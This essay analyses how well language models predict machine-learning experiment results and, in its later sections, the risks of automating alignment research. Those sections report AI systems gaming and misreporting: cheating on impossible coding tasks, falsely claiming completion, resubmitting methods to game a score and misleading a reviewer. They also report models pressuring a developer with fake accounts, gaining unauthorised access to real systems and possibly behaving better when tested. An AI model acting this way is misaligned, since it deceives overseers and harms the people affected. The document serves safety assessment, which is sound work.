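In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder task. Three models proposed changes to working programs for eight old prediction contests, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. The researchers ran each change once. Five models with no special training then read the code and the proposed change and predicted the new score. This gave 269 changes with a measured result and a prediction from every model.

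The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas, and the worst, Kimi K3, for 69%. Both did better than always predicting no improvement, which would have been right for a little over half the ideas. Predicting the size of the change was harder. R², the share of the variation in the actual changes that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for, was 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and 0.13 for Kimi K3.

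These averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one contest and 0.02 on another. Similarly, models in the CUSP test could pick the right method for an advance but could not predict whether it would happen on time.

The test may also be easier than real research. Bansal and colleagues wanted a wide range of outcomes, so they asked for half of the ideas to be plausible changes that would make the score worse. A research system mostly has to choose among ideas that somebody expects to work, and it is harder to tell a good idea from a slightly better one than from a bad one.

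Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models rate their own proposals too highly, a possible problem for AutoDiscovery. After adjusting for each model's general optimism, they found that models rated their own proposals only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models did. This comparison can't detect a preference that all five models share.

### Do models underestimate effects?

Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated the size of the changes. When they regressed the predictions on the outcomes, the slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so an idea that improved the score by two standard deviations had a predicted improvement of only about 1.2. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the predictions are too conservative and that an analyst should scale them up.

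Suppose there are two equally common kinds of idea, promising and unpromising. 75% of promising ideas raise the score by one point and 25% lower it by one point. For unpromising ideas, the percentages are reversed. If nobody can know more about an idea in advance than its kind, the best possible predictions are the average changes for the two kinds, +0.5 and −0.5. Among the ideas that raise the score, three quarters have a prediction of +0.5 and one quarter have −0.5, so their average prediction is +0.25, a quarter of the actual gain. Judged on these ideas alone, the predictor seems to greatly underestimate gains, although its predictions exactly match the average result for each kind.

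The same thing happens with any ideal predictor. If outcomes y average p whenever the prediction is p, the covariance of p and y equals the variance of p. The slope of predictions on outcomes is then

Cov(p, y) / Var(y) = Var(p) / Var(y) = R²

An ideal predictor with an R² of 0.49 would therefore have a slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope is steeper, at 0.61.

An analyst who has a prediction and wants to know the outcome needs the line that runs the other way, with outcomes as a function of predictions. Its slope should be 1. The two slopes multiply to R², so we can calculate it from the published figures:

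| Model | R² | Slope of predictions on outcomes | Slope of outcomes on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

All the slopes in the last column are below 1, so the predictions were somewhat too extreme. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the expected improvement is about 0.80 standard deviations. If the average change is close to zero, multiplying the model's predictions by 0.80 lowers their mean squared error by about 5%. Dividing them by the original slope, 0.61, would nearly double that error and make the predictions slightly worse than assuming that no idea has any effect.

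If the 269 ideas were independent, the standard error of the 0.80 would be about 0.05, but many of them build on one another, so the true uncertainty is larger. Running each idea only once adds noise to the outcomes, which flattens the regression line of predictions on outcomes but doesn't bias the regression line of outcomes on predictions.

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) examined the same problem in people. Human judgments look underconfident when researchers average them for each true probability, yet often look overconfident when researchers group the data by judgment instead. Random error in the judgments can produce both patterns in the same data. Bansal and colleagues cite a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which models overestimated effects in social-science experiments. The corrected result for machine learning points in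 the same direction, which also removes an apparent conflict between the fields.

### Records of past experiments

A model that predicts an experiment's result from general knowledge relies on a literature that leaves out most failures, which a laboratory's own records include. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much such records help. They use "research world model" to mean a model that predicts what a proposed change would do in a particular research setup. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine setups, including training small language models and making a larger one run faster.

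Claude Opus 5's ranking of new ideas had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true ranking in five setups when the prompt included no records of earlier experiments. With records from the same setup, the correlation rose to 0.77. In a separate comparison, records from other setups raised it less, from 0.63 to 0.73. In one setup, Wang and colleagues gave the same records to 13 models. The weakest model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62), so a laboratory may gain more from keeping good records than from waiting for a better model.

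Records of experiments in other setups can mislead a method that matches ideas only by similarity. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a training algorithm that had improved most of the other setups. A method that averaged the results of the most similar past experiments predicted that the variant would improve the target setup by 0.018. But that setup already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had predicted, without seeing any records, that the result would be worse by 0.035.

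Better rankings should help a model choose better experiments. Wang and colleagues simulated a project in which the model chose three experiments in each of eight rounds and saw their results. The best improvement it found was 15.8% larger when it started with records from the same setup and 11.6% larger when it started with records from other setups. These figures are averages over five simulations that drew on the same 231 experiments.

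The gains from choosing more carefully among the best ideas are less certain. When the model picked three of 16 ideas for training small language models, having records from other setups cut the average gap to the best available result from 0.0025 to 0.0012. But repeating the unchanged training run with new random seeds moved the result by 0.003 to 0.006. Some of the ideas that scored best probably had lucky runs, which no predictor could have identified in advance.

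Even so, scoring 16 ideas cost only about $6, compared with roughly $127 for a typical experiment, so the predictions would pay for themselves if they saved one experiment in twenty.

### Comparison with human researchers

Choosing experiments takes more than ranking them, because a good researcher also learns from each result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the whole process on eight unpublished machine-learning problems. The model or person being tested described experiments in words, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them, so programming skill mattered little. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one processor.

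Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with relevant experience and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. This standard favours the people, because the best of several attempts partly reflects luck, while the models' results are averages over six attempts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person.

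The problems suited automated research because the scores were quick and reliable. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method, as often happens in real research. Opus 5's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard, but with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. None of the solutions they classified, from people or models, contained a component new to the literature.

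They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from these attempts, given the earlier results from the same attempt. They repeated 24 experiments with new random seeds to estimate the error that even a perfect predictor would make. Models have closed about half the gap between that error and the error from predicting that the last score will repeat.

The strongest people started by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. The models lacked this habit, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

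### The winner's curse

Ignoring that variation is harmful because choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options that have been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) describe this problem for decisions in general in *The optimizer's curse*, and it is also known as the winner's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their illustration. Three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates are unbiased, with random errors that have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

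We can calculate the effect for Opus 5.5 from its results in the contest experiments, assuming the predictions and outcomes follow bell curves centred on zero. Suppose it ranks 16 ideas and the laboratory runs the top one. The prediction for that idea averages 1.54 standard deviations, but the actual improvement averages 1.24. Multiplying the prediction by 0.80, the slope of outcomes on predictions, removes this overestimate. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction of this kind and call it "disciplined skepticism".

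Shrinking every prediction by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. The top idea still achieves about 70% of the improvement that the best of the 16 would have brought, which matches the figure Bansal and colleagues derive from the square root of R². The ranking can change if the model is more reliable on some topics than on others. For example, a predicted improvement of 1.5 shrinks to 0.45 on a topic where the slope is 0.3, while one of 0.8 shrinks only to 0.72 where the slope is 0.9. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to choose the best option or to estimate the value of the chosen one.

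The winner's curse also affects the experimental results. If a laboratory runs ten trials of each of 20 procedures that all work 60% of the time, the highest score will average 8.7 successes. Before reporting a success rate for the winner, the laboratory should run new trials of it and base the estimate on those alone.

An idea with a lower predicted improvement can be the better one to test if its outcome is more uncertain. Suppose idea A should improve the score by 0.5, give or take 0.1, and idea B by 0.3, give or take 1. The laboratory can discard an idea that fails, so only outcomes above zero add to the value of a test. Testing A is then worth 0.50 and testing B is worth 0.57. But if the model is overconfident and states B's uncertainty as 0.3 instead of 1, testing B appears to be worth only 0.33. Overconfident ranges therefore make a laboratory too reluctant to test the ideas it knows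 least about.

### Testing ideas that the model rates low

Shrinkage and repeated trials can't help if a good idea is never tested. In the contest experiments, GPT-6 Astra had to suggest a change that would make the dog-breed program worse. It proposed a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps the program's internal weights small. Opus 5.5 predicted that the change would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but it raised the score by 1.00. Depending on the model, between 15% and 27% of the ideas proposed to lower the score raised it instead.

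A laboratory can look for such mistakes by reserving some of its experiments for ideas that the model rates low. In the example with 200 procedures, it could test the 32 highest-rated ideas and draw eight more at random from the 160 low-rated ones. It would lose little, because it would skip only the ideas ranked 33rd to 40th, the least promising of the 40 it would otherwise have tested.

If the low-rated ideas really have a 2% chance of success, the eight draws will include at least one success only 15% of the time. If the true success rate is 15%, they will include one 73% of the time. A single success is therefore a warning that the model may be rejecting good ideas. Eight failures are only weak evidence that it isn't, since the true rate could still be as high as 31%. If the laboratory repeats the exercise and has no success in four rounds, or 32 draws, that upper limit falls to about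 9%.

The eight low-rated ideas have to be drawn at random. If a technician picks the most appealing ones instead, some may well succeed, but researchers can't use the results to estimate how many good ideas remain among the other 152. The descriptions given to the model should also leave out which ideas the researchers favour, because sycophancy could otherwise determine which ideas it rates low.

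When experiments are expensive, the laboratory could try the low-rated ideas on a smaller scale. It would also need to run some high-rated ideas at both scales, to check that the small-scale results predict the full-scale ones.

The random draws also let the laboratory score the model's forecasts fairly. The laboratory should record each forecast before the experiment and give each random draw a weight of 20, because it represents 20 low-rated ideas. If one of the eight draws succeeds, the best estimate is that about 20 of the 160 low-rated ideas would have worked, although this estimate is very uncertain with only eight draws. An unweighted score would mostly measure how well the model judges the ideas it rates highly.

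## What this means for AI-assisted alignment research

A laboratory that relies on a bad prior will usually discover the error when it runs trials. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, often can't run an equivalent trial. They want to know whether a system would act against its overseers when the stakes were high, and the only direct way to find out is to give it a real opportunity to do harm.

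An analyst can't score a model's judgments about that quantity because no questions about it have known answers. Seed questions exist only for substitutes, such as how often a system will lie in an honesty test. A model could predict those results perfectly and still misjudge what they imply about the quantity itself.

Waiting doesn't produce a useful record either. Suppose one assessor gives a new system a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and another gives it 2%. A year without a catastrophe favours the first assessor by 0.999/0.98, or 1.02 to 1. Reaching 2 to 1 would take about 36 such years, if each were an independent test.

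It is easier to show that a model misbehaves than to show that it doesn't. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model put pressure on a real developer. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved them, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. Either explanation would lead to good behaviour in tests, so more tests of the same kind can't show which is right.

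### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the same institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this lack of feedback makes it risky to automate alignment research. They consider a programme in which AI agents and people study how to align the next generation of agents. The programme produces an overall safety assessment, which draws on a whole body of research to estimate the probability that an AI system is safe in a stated respect. Here "safe" means not scheming, where scheming is covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors.

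Bowkis and colleagues set aside the danger that agents sabotage the research on purpose. Their argument that the assessment could still be confident and wrong has these steps:

1. The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring.
2. Producing it involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers have to decide what results on substitutes imply about scheming, and they have to combine many pieces of evidence with related errors.
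3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents trained on human judgments do it.
4. Errors in AI-generated research will be harder to notice than errors in human research.
5. Other fields eventually correct such errors by testing ideas against the world. In alignment, an overoptimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.
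6. Agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time. Human approval isn't enough to train them, because people will approve some of the errors.

The history of science supports the second step. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, despite lacking evidence for it. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

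Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth step. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to repeat each other's mistakes, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read carefully. Eventually their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

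These reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These figures include only cases that researchers caught, so they don't show that AI-generated research has more undetected errors than human research.

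The fifth step is too strong for failures that already appear in weaker systems, because developers can see those failures, learn which remedies worked and apply the lesson to the next generation. The step is most convincing for a failure that first appears in a system capable of serious damage, or a failure that a capable system can hide.

### Ten reassuring papers

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem of related errors by imagining ten papers written by agents, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. The example has no numbers, but adding a few simple assumptions shows how much the shared theory matters.

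Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming before anyone reads the papers, or odds of 0.25. Each paper has a 0.9 chance of being reassuring if the system is safe and a 0.3 chance if it is scheming, so a reassuring paper is three times as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring ones have a combined likelihood ratio of 3^10, or 59,049. The odds of scheming fall to 0.25/59,049, which is about 4 in a million.

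Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that each paper would then be reassuring with a chance of 0.9 whether or not the system was scheming. The probability of ten reassuring papers is

- if the system is safe: 0.9^10 = 0.349
- if the system is scheming: 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 = 0.0349

The combined ratio is only about 10, and the chance of scheming is 2.4%, more than 5,000 times the earlier figure. Nearly all of that 2.4% comes from the case in which the theory is false.

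Additional papers of the same kind barely change this result:

| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% doubt about the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

If c is the chance that the theory is false, n papers have a combined ratio of

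1 / (c + (1 − c)/3^n)

which never exceeds 1/c. This resembles the limit on the effective number of sources in a panel. To bring the chance of scheming down to 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to be so sure of the theory that c was 1 in 2,500.

Agreement among ten reassuring papers is only weak evidence that the theory is false, raising the probability of that from 10% to 12%. If a false theory guaranteed that every paper would be reassuring, the same agreement would be stronger evidence that the theory is false, and the chance of scheming would be 5.7%.

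Any independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of three, such as a single paper of the same strength that didn't rely on the theory, would lower the chance of scheming from 2.4% to 0.8%. Testing the theory itself could lower the chance more, to 0.25% if the tests reduced the doubt about the theory from 10% to 1%.

The hard limit applies only if the papers are worthless when the theory is false. Suppose they are weaker instead, and each has a 0.75 chance of being reassuring about a scheming system. Ten reassuring papers would then leave a 0.4% chance of scheming, and more would lower it further. Someone has to judge which case is closer to the truth, and the papers may not help with that.

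Researchers can't always find such dependence by comparing papers two at a time. Suppose two papers are each wrong half the time, independently of each other, and a third is wrong whenever exactly one of the first two is. The errors of any two papers are uncorrelated, but the majority is wrong three times out of four. If all three papers were independent, the majority would be wrong only half the time.

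Bowkis and colleagues add that the dependence can change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time. Reading only a few key papers makes the dependence simpler to analyse, but if an agent chose them, the assessment relies on the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

### What automated researchers can already do

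Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on problems where success is easier to measure. They chose ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and measured each in small open models with three to five public benchmarks.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to another copy of Opus 4.8 for approval. Training the target model with an approved method was limited to about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it had closed. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved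 scored zero overall.

The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the automated audits, which simulate multi-turn adversarial situations. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. This supports the worry about substitutes, but it also shows that using several different ones can help.

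The methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck may have inflated it (the winner's curse). But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so developers have good reason to use agents for this kind of work even if the best people could do better.

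The agents' proposals were also very similar. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% trained it on preferences between answers. The agents could read each other's results, so some of the similarity came from useful copying. But a hundred such proposals would still contain far fewer than a hundred independent ideas.

Known failures are the easier case because researchers have already defined them and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of harder tasks and warn that some failures will be new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour of training.

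### The optimists' case and the reply

In 2022, the alignment researcher Jan Leike outlined a plan for automating alignment research, which Bowkis and colleagues drew on for their own sketch. Leike later distinguished "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from "fuzzy" ones. For example, writing code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies is fuzzy. An optimist can argue that agents should take over the crisp tasks first, leaving people more time for the rest. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

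Tasks that seem crisp contain fuzzy ones. For example, an agent that searches for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Each decision is small, but together they can determine whether the final assessment is right.

Another reason for optimism is that a small amount of expert feedback can be enough to train a model well. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. Most of its feedback came from a judge based on Haiku itself, which they regularly updated with detailed comments from an expert. The resulting plans scored as well as those from a model trained on the expert's grades throughout training, but required only a tenth as many expert grades.

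The expert, however, was Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model from the same family. Higher scores from Opus 4.5 counted as success, but they don't establish that the experiments would have been informative. When Ye and Benton never updated the weaker judge, the expert's scores rose at first, then fell as Haiku learned to write plans that the weaker judge scored highly. They could see when to stop because they had a better judge for comparison, but no such judge exists for the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

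A more ambitious proposal is to train models to predict the results of alignment experiments. Models can already predict many machine-learning results. A model that can predict how other systems will behave in honesty tests may have learned what makes them honest. It might then be good at designing new tests or judging whether a system is scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that this training is only as good as the tests. If a scheming system would pass an honesty test, a perfect forecaster will predict that it passes. The forecaster's excellent record would give no sign that the system was scheming.

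Chen and colleagues suggest something closer to a real seed question. Developers could train a forecaster on past generations of models, asking it to predict new or rare failures in one generation from what people knew about the previous one. Those failures are now known, so the forecaster's answers can be scored. But there have been few generations, and failures within a generation often have common causes, so 200 questions about ten generations might provide only a little more evidence than ten questions would. Also, if a failure exists but nobody has found it, a forecaster that answered "no" would be scored as correct.

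Small risks accumulate over successive generations of models, which weakens optimists' hope that the problem will stay manageable if each generation has to assess a successor only slightly more capable than itself. If ten successive assessments each leave a 2.4% chance of scheming, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one generation is scheming is about 22%. If all ten rely on the same theory, the total risk is lower, but an error in that theory could undermine every assessment.

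Bowkis and colleagues see two possible routes to automating alignment research. One is to train agents on easier tasks and learn to predict when the skill will transfer. The other is to break a hard judgment into parts that people can check, for example through debate, in which two agents argue and a person judges a single disputed point. This may make an individual claim easier to check, but existing methods don't provide a way to recombine many uncertain claims whose errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues say there has been minimal progress on training agents for such tasks, citing a 2025 post by Leike.

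### When a model judges its relatives

Chen and colleagues also had a model align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and gave the early Opus 4.8 an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

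This is impressive for so little data, but the score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, and the audit covers only ten kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Throughout the study, models checked the conduct of related models. Opus 4.8 reviewed the work of the Opus 4.8 agents and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The count includes only the cheating that the reviewer caught. If it catches 80% of cheating, there were about 49 cases, and if it catches half, there were 78.

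A model that reviews an agent's work may miss the same faults the agent missed, even if the two come from different companies, because models share many errors. Researchers can measure this overlap by planting faults and counting how many get past two reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of them. If their errors were independent, only 4% would get past both. If 15% do, the second reviewer has caught just a quarter of the faults that the first one missed.

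Related models also provide evidence about each other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment partly on the company's experience with earlier models, and it includes Claude's review of that assessment. Earlier models in the same family are a natural source of base rates. But if Anthropic checked them for hidden misalignment with the same methods, and those methods don't work, the earlier models would also appear to be free of it.

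Improving a reviewer doesn't help it find problems in records it isn't given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Staff discovered the omission while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

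### METR as an outside check

METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's judgments about its own models. It has done so since at least October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published METR's review alongside an internal one in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research and development was very low.

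In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In October, three METR researchers examined that judgment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

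The difference in reasons matters more than the agreement on the rating. If the models were safe because they couldn't do much damage, that reason will stop applying as models become more capable. Their good record is also weaker evidence about their successors, because it doesn't show that a system able to cause a catastrophe would avoid causing one.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could find faults in the reasoning but had little chance of discovering evidence the report left out, so their review was not a second measurement of the risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

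A later METR team had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of material they can't see.

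Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are often too imprecise to verify. An evaluator's general endorsement of such a claim would therefore add little.

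In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) raises a different objection, that METR isn't independent enough to act as a check at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its willingness to criticise Anthropic's methods is evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever the company writes. But people who share assumptions can criticise each other sincerely and still make the same mistake, so a second evaluator with a different background would be valuable.

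### What researchers can do

Some methods that work for scientific priors also work in alignment research, but only on the parts of an assessment that researchers can check.

Before each experiment, assessors should record how probable each possible result would be if the system were safe, and how probable it would be if the system were scheming. This fixes the strength of the evidence in advance, so assessors are less tempted to treat a good result as strong evidence and explain away a bad one. Chen and colleagues already froze each agent's description of its method before the agent saw any results, and they could add these probabilities to the same document.

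Researchers can partly check the probabilities by running the experiment on models deliberately trained to misbehave. If 12 of 20 such models pass a test that only 30% of scheming systems were expected to pass, then passing it is weaker evidence against scheming than the test's designers thought. The pass rate may be different for systems that learned to scheme without anyone intending it.

The request for an assessment should be neutral. Telling an agent to write the case for a system's safety gives it the kind of task in which Botas and colleagues found more sycophancy. It would be better to ask for the probability of scheming without mentioning the planned release date or the developer's own estimate.

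As in a Delphi panel, several assessors should answer that request separately, including models from different developers and people from outside the company. Giving them different evidence helps, because assessors who all read the same summary will miss whatever it leaves out. An outlying answer is worth reading closely, since its author may be the only one to have noticed an assumption the others share.

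Assessors should also list the assumptions that many papers share and give each a probability of being false. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks for this purpose, which are diagrams that show how uncertain claims depend on one another. A simple table is enough to start. Suppose the ten papers rely on three assumptions, and would be uninformative if any of them were false:

| Shared assumption | Chance that it is false | Chance of scheming if this is the only doubt |
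|---|---|---|
| The system behaves the same way in tests and in use | 10% | 2.4% |
| Results from smaller models carry over to larger ones | 5% | 1.2% |
| The models that graded the results have no common blind spot | 3% | 0.7% |

If the three doubts are independent, the chance that at least one assumption is false is 17%, and the chance of scheming is 4.1%. A study that reduced the first doubt from 10% to 2% would lower the chance of scheming to 2.4%, while removing the third doubt entirely would lower it only to 3.5%. The table therefore helps researchers choose the next experiment. It should also have a row for assumptions nobody has thought of, which researchers could estimate from how often an unstated assumption undermined earlier alignment papers.

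Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test how well agents combine evidence. Agents could predict sets of related events with known outcomes, or judge research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. In another exercise, one team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would use agents to help find them. That would show which errors reviewers miss, although planted errors may be easier to find than the ones agents make naturally.

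None of these exercises can confirm the probability that a shared theory is false. If reasonable assessors put that probability anywhere from 5% to 30%, the chance of scheming given the ten papers is between 1.2% and 7%. A developer willing to deploy a system with a 2% chance of scheming, but not one with a 5% chance, would first have to narrow the disagreement about the theory, and an eleventh paper that relied on the same theory wouldn't help.
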